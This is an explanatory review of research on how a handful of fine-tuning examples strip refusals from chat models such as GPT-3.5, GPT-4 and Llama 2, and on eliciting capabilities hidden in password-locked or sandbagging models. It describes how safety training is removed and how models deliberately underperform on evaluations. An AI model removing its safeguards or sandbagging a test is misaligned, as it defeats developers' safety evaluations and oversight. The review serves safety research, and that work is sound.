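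## How few examples remove refusals

In October and November 2023, three research groups reported that small amounts of fine-tuning could make leading chat models stop refusing harmful requests. Meta had recently published the weights of its Llama 2 models, and OpenAI had begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. The groups needed between 10 and 340 examples for their main results, compared with the about 100,000 that Meta had used in Llama 2's safety training.

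### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, with five passes over the data. They then tested each model on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5. Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates for Llama 2.

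*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained eight open models from five organizations on 100 such pairs. Before this training, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful test questions. Afterward, they answered between 98.0% and 99.5%, although the questions came from three categories that the training data left out. The training was in English, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples for this model from 50 to 2,000.

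Zhan, Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 on 340 prompt-response pairs (*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, 2023). The original model answered 4 of 59 harmful test prompts, and the fine-tuned model answered 56. One of the researchers judged the answers and counted partly harmful ones as successes.

| Study | Model | Distinct harmful examples | Passes over the data | Score before | Score after |
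|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 5 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 5 | 1.8% | 87.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 5 | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 | 5 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 50 | 5 | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | 5 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 50 | not stated | 0% | 93.0% |
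| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 100 | 15 | 0% | 99.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 500 | not stated | 0% | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 2,000 | not stated | 0% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | not stated | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The models lost little of their general ability. Llama 2 13B averaged 55.8 on six tests of general ability before Yang and colleagues trained it on 100 examples, and 55.1 afterward. GPT-4's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.0% to 81.3%.

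### Reading the table as a curve

GPT-3.5 Turbo's three scores are within 5 points of each other and don't rise steadily. With 330 test requests, a rate near 89% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the curve is flat or nearly flat from 10 examples on. Even if the true ceiling were 100%, the halfway score would be 50.9%, well below the 88.8% the model reached after 10 examples. The half-effect dose is therefore below 10 examples, but these results can't show whether it is 8 or 1.

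Llama 2 7B does have a measurable slope. Its score rose by 30 points between 10 and 50 examples, then stayed level. That rise is more than three times the widest gap between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues found. Ten examples produced slightly more than half the full effect, so the half-effect dose is also below 10, but probably not far below. A Hill curve through the scores at 0, 10 and 50 examples has a half-effect dose of 8 to 9 for any steepness (h) from 1 to 5. If the ten-example score were 9 points higher or lower, the estimate would move to about 6 or 10, respectively.

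Every run made five passes in batches of ten, so the number of weight updates also rose, from 5 to 25 to 50. The slope could therefore come from the additional data, the additional updates or both.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first, and varied only the number of passes over them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. This is one of the few early results with doses on both sides of the midpoint. If each pass over one example counts as one exposure, drawing straight lines between the scores gives a half-effect dose of 47 to 51 exposures, depending on whether the ceiling is 87% or 100%.

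Llama 2 7B responded sooner to the obedience examples, with 54.2% after three passes, 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten. After five passes over ten examples, the harmful pairs had the larger effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo (88.8% against 49.1%), but the obedience examples had the larger effect on Llama 2 (72.1% against 50.0%). The more effective data set can therefore depend on the model, or on training settings that OpenAI does not disclose.

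The height of the plateau depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues counted any answer other than a refusal as a violation, and Llama 2 13B reached 99.5% after 100 examples. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that GPT-4 gave its top harmfulness score, and Llama 2 7B reached 80.0% after the same number of examples. Yang and colleagues' human raters put 76% of answers in the most harmful of five grades, which is close to Qi and colleagues' result.

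He, Xia and Henderson (2024) check this more directly in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They trained Llama 2 7B on the same 100 harmful examples for the same five passes. Afterward, 95.3% of its answers contained no refusal phrase, but only 65.8% got the top harmfulness score from a different and somewhat stricter judge. Between two thirds and four fifths of the answers were fully harmful.

A curve for "does not refuse" would probably plateau at fewer examples than one for "gives complete harmful help". When Zhan and colleagues cut their data to a tenth, about 30 examples, GPT-4 still answered nearly all the test prompts, but more of its answers were only partly harmful. On 16 harder prompts, the model trained on all 340 examples answered 10 when asked directly.

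If a model's harmfulness score is already high before fine-tuning, the dose-response curve can be impossible to see. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's average harmfulness only from 4.33 to 4.85 on a five-point scale. In Qi and colleagues' version of the same test, the score rose from 1.13 to 4.75. The smaller rise is not evidence that the model resisted fine-tuning, because its score started near the maximum.

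At the top of the range, adding more examples has almost no further effect. Yang and colleagues' rate rose by half a percentage point between 100 and 2,000 examples. On TamperBench, a later benchmark for safeguards, harm rates are nearly identical after 500 and 1,000 harmful examples.

### One prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration* (February 2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft used reinforcement learning on a single, comparatively mild prompt to train 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each model then fulfilled between 76% and 98% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, more than it had before training.

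The clearest case is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It fulfilled 13% of the requests before training and 93% afterward. After training, it fulfilled at least 60% in each of the 44 categories, nearly all of them unrelated to the training prompt. Six of the 15 models already fulfilled more than half of the requests before training, which left less room for an increase. The smallest increase was 15 points, from 76% to 91%. The choice of test again made a large difference, since GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 46% on StrongREJECT, which also grades the content of the answers.

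Most models kept most of their general ability, though a few had large losses. Gemma 2 9B's scores for knowledge and mathematics changed by a point or less. However, Qwen3-14B fell from 92.1% to 70.6% on grade-school mathematics, and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers fell from 58.6% to 25.0% on a test of following instructions. In those two cases, the measured response included damage to the model as well as loss of refusals.

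For three of the models, Russinovich and colleagues repeatedly halved the full set of prompts until only one was left. The method remained effective throughout, so a curve plotted against the number of distinct prompts does not rise. A curve plotted against the number of scored answers might rise, but that number differed between models because training stopped at different times.

### How the kind of data changes potency

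Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' runs on Alpaca and Dolly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models for one pass over about 52,000 Alpaca examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2 7B's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised both rates somewhat less. Ten explicitly harmful examples raised both rates more than Alpaca did, although Alpaca has roughly 5,000 times as many examples.

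This gap could reflect lower potency, a lower ceiling or both. In Qi and colleagues' tests, more passes over Alpaca did not reliably raise the harmfulness rate, which suggests a lower ceiling. They suspect that overfitting made the models worse at giving harmful answers too. But the ceiling is not low for every model, since in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, harmless data raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

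Harmless examples also differ greatly from one another. He et al. ranked Alpaca's examples by two measures of their similarity to known harmful ones inside Llama 2 7B. They then trained the model on sets of 100 examples, with five passes over each set and five random seeds.

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Fully harmful answers afterward |
|---|---|
| 100 examples least similar to harmful ones | 3.8% |
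| 100 random examples | 13.0% |
| 100 random examples with lists | 39.4% |
| 100 random mathematics examples | 56.3% |
| 100 examples most similar to harmful ones | 66.5% or 71.0%, depending on the measure |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| All of Alpaca, one pass | 34.6% |

The 100 most similar examples had about the same effect as 100 explicitly harmful ones, and twice the effect of the whole collection they came from. He and colleagues did not try smaller sets, so their scores show how much the effect of 100 examples can vary, but not by what factor the half-effect doses differ.

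Similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data used for *safety* training seems to matter less. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, did their own safety training of Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 or 5,000 examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data. After harmless fine-tuning, the models trained on similar safety examples had harm rates 3 to 7 points higher than those trained on dissimilar ones. The paper's headline difference of 10.33 points matches a run in which the researchers also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

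Some of this difference may be noise. In one comparison, randomly chosen safety data left the model with a harm rate of 56%, higher than with similar data (48%) or dissimilar data (45%). Against 100 explicitly harmful examples, dissimilar safety data gave no clear benefit over similar data, with harm rates of 70% and 76% compared with 67% and 77%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. Some harmless data may weaken refusals because it trains the model to answer questions it would otherwise have refused. They created harmless questions that a model tends to refuse and paired them with ordinary, harmless answers. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.82 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after ordinary data and 4.64 after explicitly harmful data.

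In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and varied how often the model originally refused the questions. They prepared four sets of 100 questions with identical answers, of which the model originally refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%. After the same number of updates on each set, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The dose in this dose-response curve is how strongly the training contradicts the model's existing behavior. The result fits the formula for supervised fine-tuning, in which improbable answers have a larger effect. Each point comes from a single seed, so the small step from 1.62 to 1.72 means little, but the overall rise is substantial.

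Wang and colleagues also varied the share of these examples in a set of 1,000. As the share rose from 10% to 100%, the proportion of harmful requests the model did not refuse rose from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase above a share of 70%. The half-effect dose was therefore around 700 examples or more, compared with fewer than 10 explicitly harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The ceiling was also lower, with an average harmfulness score of only 2.47 at a share of 100%, so many of the answers that were not refusals were not very harmful.

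Examples that remove refusals in older models may not work as well on newer ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models from 2024 and 2025 on He and colleagues' 100 selected examples and on Qi and colleagues' obedience examples. Both sets had little effect, and harmfulness scores on one benchmark were between 1.00 and 1.59. But in He and colleagues' own tests, Llama 3 8B gave fully harmful answers to 57% of requests after training on the selected examples, compared with 26% after training on random ones. The newer models may be more robust to such data, or the difference may come from the training method, since Wang and colleagues used LoRA and He and colleagues trained all the weights.

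The effect also depends on what else the data set contains. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to Wang and colleagues' 1,000 left the non-refusal rate at 79% or more in seven of eight mixtures. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Adding examples of refusals has a much stronger effect. When Qi and colleagues added 10, 50 or 100 of them to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0%, respectively.

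### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

One proposed explanation for how ten examples can undo so much safety training is that the training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, just enough to begin a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and changing the opening tends to produce help instead. In the paper's experiments, a model without safety training became about as safe as a safety-trained one when its answers were made to start with a simple refusal phrase. If safety training changes so little, a few examples could plausibly reverse it.

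Results from He and colleagues partly support this. They rewrote the answers in the same 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which changed the opening of each answer but hardly its content. The share of fully harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. He and colleagues suggest that the training may have replaced the model's usual apology with the beginning of a list.

But the original random answers didn't begin with refusals either, and they had only a small effect, so training a model to begin its answers helpfully is evidently not enough. It may matter that the lists all began the same way, since training repeatedly on one opening would make the model more likely to use it everywhere.

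Shallow alignment, the dependence of refusals on a response's first few tokens, can explain why refusals are easy to replace on the training questions, but not why the change sometimes spreads to other requests and sometimes doesn't. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmless questions with the same answers. The model had originally refused 94% of the questions in the first set and 91% in the second. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful test requests after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. The questions in the first set shared a superficial feature in a predictable place, and Wang and colleagues think the model learned to ignore that feature and otherwise kept refusing. Each result comes from one seed, but a fourteenfold difference is unlikely to be chance.

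How shallow safety training is also depends on how developers train the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before answering. Its safety training changes token probabilities throughout that assessment, most strongly near the decision on whether to answer, and hardly at all afterward.

### A single internal direction

A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a pattern of change across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing it from the activations largely disabled refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. If refusal depends on one direction, fine-tuning on any type of harmful request would weaken that direction, and so weaken refusals of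 all the other types.

The breadth of the change fits this prediction. Training on one prompt affected 44 categories of request in GPT-OSS-20B, and training in English affected answers in Chinese and French. But Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals more in some categories than others, with malware and fraud among the worst affected. This could still be consistent with a single direction if the model was closer to answering those requests before fine-tuning.

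Later work has found a more complicated mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because a request is unclear, and found a different direction for each. But adjusting the model along any of these directions had much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a core that all the kinds share. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse.

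Russinovich and colleagues identified a small group of directions related to refusal in Gemma 2 9B before and after their single-prompt training. Removing the group found before training from the original model cut refusals of 42 harmful requests from 100% to 29%. The group found after training had rotated by an average of 29 degrees, and removing it from the original model instead cut refusals only to 62%. The training therefore altered the refusal mechanism rather than simply deleting it.

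The training also changed how harmful the model judged requests to be. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9 before and after training. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. If the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, removing only a refusal direction should have left those ratings mostly unchanged.

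A version of GPT-OSS-20B from which others had removed the refusal direction fulfilled 70% of the requests in SORRY-Bench and averaged 18% on StrongREJECT, while the version fine-tuned on a single prompt scored 93% and 46%. For Qwen3-14B, the version without the refusal direction scored higher on both. A shared mechanism probably helps the effect of a few examples spread across categories, but fine-tuning is not the same as removing one direction.

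### Behavior that was already present

Ten examples can't teach a model the contents of answers to 330 different harmful requests. The model must have learned most of that material in pretraining, and the general habit of answering questions during its training as an assistant. On this view, safety training suppresses an existing behavior, and fine-tuning only has to remove the suppression.

Hsiung and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they trained a version of Llama 2 7B to follow instructions without any safety data. Its harm rate was 63.3%. The version trained with their full set of about 7,700 safety examples had a harm rate of 3.3%. Training that version on 100 harmful examples raised its rate to 64.0%, almost exactly the rate of the version without safety data.

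After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the safety-trained model had a harm rate of 64.0%, close to the 63.3% that the model without safety data had before fine-tuning. The match is partly a coincidence, because the same examples raised the second model's rate to 75.3% even though it had no safety training to undo. The safety-trained model's lower rate suggests it kept some protection. The loss of suppression explains most of the rise in its harm rate, but the harmful examples also made the models more willing to comply than ordinary instruction training had.

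Russinovich and colleagues also applied their method to a safety-trained image model, using prompts from one category of unsafe content. The rate of unsafe images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on two other categories was smaller and less consistent. They suggest the image model had never learned some of the unsafe content well, so removing a restriction could not reveal it. That would explain why training on one category affects other categories more in language models, whose training text covers almost every subject.

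A model's existing ability to give harmful answers can explain how broadly its behavior changes and how high its rate of harmful answers can rise better than it explains how few examples are needed. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless examples and found that it gave fully harmful answers 13% of the time after training on 100 random examples, and up to 71% of the time after training on 100 chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. The model started with the same knowledge in both cases, so the number of examples needed depends on how directly they counteract the suppression of harmful answers.

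## How few examples bring out a hidden capability

Ten examples can remove a model's refusals largely because the model already knows how to give the refused answers. A few examples can similarly bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. For instance, a model may fail a programming problem it is able to solve, because the tester hasn't found the right prompt or because earlier training taught the model to answer badly. Researchers call such an ability a latent capability, and bringing it out is called elicitation. If developers miss a latent capability when they test a new model for dangerous abilities, the model looks safer than it is. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, would have the same effect.

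To measure how much fine-tuning it takes to elicit a hidden capability, experimenters need to know beforehand what the model can do, and in natural cases they rarely do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid abilities on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Most later experiments on hidden capabilities use their method or a variant.

### Locking an ability behind a password

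For programming, the procedure had four steps:

1. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder 7B, a capable open model, on solutions by GPT-4 and collected its answers to a set of problems.
2. They trained a much weaker model, Pythia 1B, to imitate those answers, so that it would at least attempt each problem, and collected its poor answers.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of DeepSeek Coder on both sets. If the prompt contained the password, the model learned to give the strong answer. If the prompt contained no password or a wrong one, the model learned to give the weak answer.
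4. They tested this password-locked model on new problems, with the password and without it.

The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is the baseline. The experimenter then fine-tunes the locked model without the password and calculates how much of the gap between the two scores the training closes.

### One demonstration, repeated hundreds of times

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four realistic tasks, then trained them on demonstrations (problems paired with good answers). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge.

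| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations that recovered most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Few, but the score stayed well below the ceiling |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

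A model can get a lot of training from a single demonstration by seeing it repeatedly. For sets of fewer than 256 demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues tried 256, 512 and 1,024 total exposures and kept whichever gave the best test score. The model therefore saw a single demonstration at least 256 times, and each of four demonstrations at least 64 times. On the tasks with long answers, test scores barely change with the number of distinct demonstrations, but this doesn't show how few exposures would have been enough.

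For programming and mathematics, the half-effect dose is often below one distinct example.

MMLU probably needs more demonstrations because each one contains so little information. The correct choice among four letters carries about 2 bits, so 300 answers carry about 600 bits, while a single working program can be hundreds of tokens long. Greenblatt and colleagues add that long answers are harder to memorize. They also trained the MMLU models with a tenth of the learning rate they used elsewhere, which could explain some of the difference.

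### Poor demonstrations lower the ceiling

When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far below their own score with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they got. In terms of the Hill equation, poor demonstrations lower Emax.

Training on good answers can also bring out only part of a capability if the model has trouble imitating them. On the bug-explaining task, training on GPT-4's reference explanations left a large performance gap, while training on explanations from the strong version of the same model nearly closed it.

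Part of the effect doesn't depend on good answers. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a few more of the weak answers the models had already learned to imitate. This should have changed nothing, but scores rose on two of the four tasks. The rise was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, and largest with four times as many epochs. This suggests that almost any further training weakens this kind of lock a little.

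### Unlocking one ability can unlock others

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single subject and tested them on others. In mathematics, training on one area or difficulty level fully unlocked the rest. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, though separate passwords made the locks weaker. On MMLU, the amount of transfer varied by subject.

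Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) got a different result on transfer in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a password was present, and a second team had to find those two. The two sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, about ten times the size of the models from 2024. A single correct demonstration from a test on which the model was sandbagging restored full performance on that test in both models, but demonstrations from other tests did not.

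The two findings are probably compatible. In the 2024 experiments, the locked models answered badly in every subject, so a good answer in any subject conflicted with the locked behavior. Taylor and colleagues' models already did well on the tests they weren't sandbagging, so training on good answers to those tests had almost nothing to correct. An experimenter who trains a model on a task it already does well could therefore use many examples and see no effect.

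Some of the honest models also improved after one demonstration. The second team classified only two of the five models correctly, even though it was allowed to fine-tune them. A higher score after a few examples shows that the model could do better than it did, but not that its ability had been hidden.

### Where reinforcement learning failed

Sometimes nobody can write good demonstrations, but a program can check answers, for example by running code against its tests. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several methods for such cases. The simplest was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model answered 640 problems and was then trained on the best 64 answers, for a total of 32,000 scored answers. This closed most of the gap for programming and for explaining bugs.

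Reinforcement learning did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, which almost never solves math problems. It can only strengthen good answers that the model happens to produce. If a locked model solves 1 problem in 100, a round of 640 answers contains about six correct ones. If it solves 1 in 10,000, most rounds contain none, and the model has nothing useful to learn from. For the same reason, models locked to produce random tokens didn't improve at all in most runs.

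The effect of reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the model's starting score, and this dependence could easily be mistaken for a threshold in the dose. A few mediocre demonstrations can overcome a low starting score. When Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the model briefly on answers from the somewhat better Pythia 7B, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps.

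### Locks built to resist elicitation

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a password-locked model harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that changes the model's internal activations, not only its answers, when the password is missing. They then compared fine-tuning with two other ways of bringing out the hidden ability, prompting (rewording or extending the input) and steering (adding to the activations while the model runs).

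On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, while steering failed on both. On programming, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken models' ability. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fine-tune where they can, and that combining methods helps.

That advice depends on the number of demonstrations. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested the same released models with only four demonstrations and five runs per condition. The table shows accuracy and, for fine-tuning, the standard deviation between runs.

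| Locked model | Starting the answer for the model | Five solved examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked Mistral, base version | 57% | 58% | 28% ± 17 |
| Password-locked Mistral, instruction-tuned | 50% | 51% | 18% ± 4 |
| Circuit-broken Mistral, base version | 61% | 27% | 58% ± 2 |
| Circuit-broken Mistral, instruction-tuned | 25% | 28% | 29% ± 11 |

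Fine-tuning beat the better of the two prompting methods only for the last model, and by one point. This fits the 2024 finding that multiple-choice tasks take hundreds of demonstrations. The demonstrations may also have been a poor match, because Niyigaba and colleagues took them from MMLU, while the makers had locked the models on a test of hazardous knowledge. Oddly, the circuit-broken base model recovered more than the ordinary one, though it should have been harder to unlock.

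Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models prompted to answer wrongly. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on four demonstrations raised its accuracy on grade-school science from about 18% to an average of 77% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. With a spread that wide, at least one run must have scored below about a third. At very small doses, an average can therefore combine runs with high accuracy and runs with low accuracy, and a smooth curve through the averages would not show how either kind of run behaved.

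Part of that variation comes from how the training spreads over the weights. Niyigaba and colleagues found the attention heads (the units that make up attention layers) whose coordination changed most under sandbagging, then trained a few parameters on those heads alone. With the same four demonstrations, Qwen3-32B's average rose to 89% and the standard deviation fell to 3 points.

### Matching fine-tuning without changing the weights

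*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reexamines the failure of steering. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations, so their final value depends on their starting value. Reference-grafting instead sets them to a value measured beforehand.

They run the locked model on about 40 questions twice, with the password and without it, and record the activations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, in which the locked and unlocked states differ. They also record how far along that direction the activations lie when the password is present, which is the reference value t. Then, while the model answers new questions without the password, they change its activations a to

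$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

The middle term removes the model's current position along v, and the last term adds the reference position. Everything else in the activations stays the same. Le and colleagues do this at five layers chosen by an algorithm and do not change the weights.

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94 to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103%. (A figure above 100% means the model scored slightly better than it had with the password.) A random direction recovered at most 1%. On Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked models, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for the two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. On programming, it recovered 92 to 105% for three models specialized in code and 39% for a general one.

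The number of question pairs is also a dose, but the pairs are used for measurement rather than training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one pair recovered 91% of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Two pairs recovered 97%, five recovered 100%, and using fifty gave no further improvement.

Le and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit, moving the activations gradually from the locked position to the unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low, rose sharply when the activations had moved about 61% of the way, and then levelled off. The rise from 10% to 90% of the effect took only about a third of the distance. If the rise is centered on the 61% point, the Hill coefficient is about 8, which is very steep. Some of this steepness may come from the measure, because the test records only which letter the model prefers.

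Grafting matches fine-tuning in its results but, unlike fine-tuning, requires examples of the model behaving honestly. Le and colleagues got these by using the password, but an evaluator who had the password could type it in and wouldn't need grafting. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, from correct answers on a harmless task, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap on a hazardous-knowledge test.

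The method also assumes that the lock stays in one place. After Le and colleagues added circuit breaking to a small Qwen model, grafting recovered −11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Fine-tuning worked much better on Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models, so the result seems to depend on the model, the task or the amount of training. On one of those released models, grafting appeared to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the preferred letter. The full answers were often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent ones.

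### Counting trained parameters instead of examples

Even one demonstration can change a model's behavior too much to show where the curve begins, so some researchers limit how many of the model's parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) gives the clearest published curve of this kind. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the results across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

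The horizontal axis of that curve is almost certainly the logarithm of the number of parameters. On a plain scale, a logistic curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would already be at 49% with no trained parameters at all. On a logarithmic scale, the logistic curve is the same as the Hill equation, and the two points determine its steepness:

$$\left(\frac{10{,}000}{100}\right)^h = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln 100} \approx 0.64$$

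This curve is shallow, so going from 10% to 90% of the effect would take about a thousand times as many parameters, from roughly 3 to roughly 3,100. With h = 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, the same change takes only a nineteenfold increase.

The slope h = 0.64 is an illustration, because the published ranges allow quite different values. If half the effect came at 100 parameters and 95% at 1,000, h would be 1.28. If half came at 10 parameters and 95% at 10,000, h would be 0.43. "Up to 50%" also means that some tasks recovered less than half with 100 parameters, so their curves would lie further to the right.

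Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer parameters, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, lets many layers share the same few trained numbers. The table shows how much of the gap two sizes of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 recovered, based on average scores on six mathematics tests. Full training of each model counts as 100%.

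| Trained parameters, 3B model | Gap recovered | Trained parameters, 7B model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | 13 | 66% |
| 63 | 47% | 49 | 62% |
| 252 | 80% | 196 | 87% |
| 504 | 88% | 392 | 95% |
| 8,064 | 82% | 6,272 | 91% |
| 129,024 | 93% | 100,352 | 96% |

The 3-billion-parameter model has a half-effect dose of about 70 trained parameters. The larger model's is below 13, but its exact value is unknown because 13 was the smallest dose in the table and already recovered two thirds of the gap. Morris and colleagues found the same trend in other models in the series, with larger ones needing fewer trained parameters to come close to their best score.

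The dose needed also varies between models of the same size. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialized in mathematics, recovered only 29% with 196 parameters and 70% with 392. Its half-effect dose is therefore at least 15 times that of the ordinary model of the same size.

These runs limited how much the model could store by training only thirteen parameters, but the amount of training was ordinary. They used 8,523 problems with 8 answers each for three epochs, or about 200,000 scored answers.

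The training method matters too. With 13 trained parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 91% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. With 120, it scored 95% and 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think supervised training uses up its limited capacity on every detail of the demonstrations, relevant or not, while a reward picks out only what makes an answer correct.

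### Reasoning from a thousand solutions or one problem

Mathematics is a useful natural case to compare with the artificial locks, because nobody hid the reasoning ability that these experiments brought out. The idea that a small data set could be enough goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which used 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The paper interpreted this as evidence that the model had learned nearly all its knowledge in pretraining. *LIMO* and *s1*, both from 2025, applied the idea to reasoning and obtained large gains in competition mathematics from about a thousand worked solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can work with a single training problem in certain settings, as Morris and colleagues note.

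A run on one problem still trains on many scored answers, so the difference in potency is not a thousand to one. The thousand solutions are also an upper bound on the dose needed for a large gain, not a half-effect dose.

Some of these gains may be changes in the form of the answer. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes only its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Kopiczko and colleagues' results support this, since part of their models' gain came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, in bits, of what a model learns from its data. It also distinguishes an early stage of learning the format from acquiring the ability itself.

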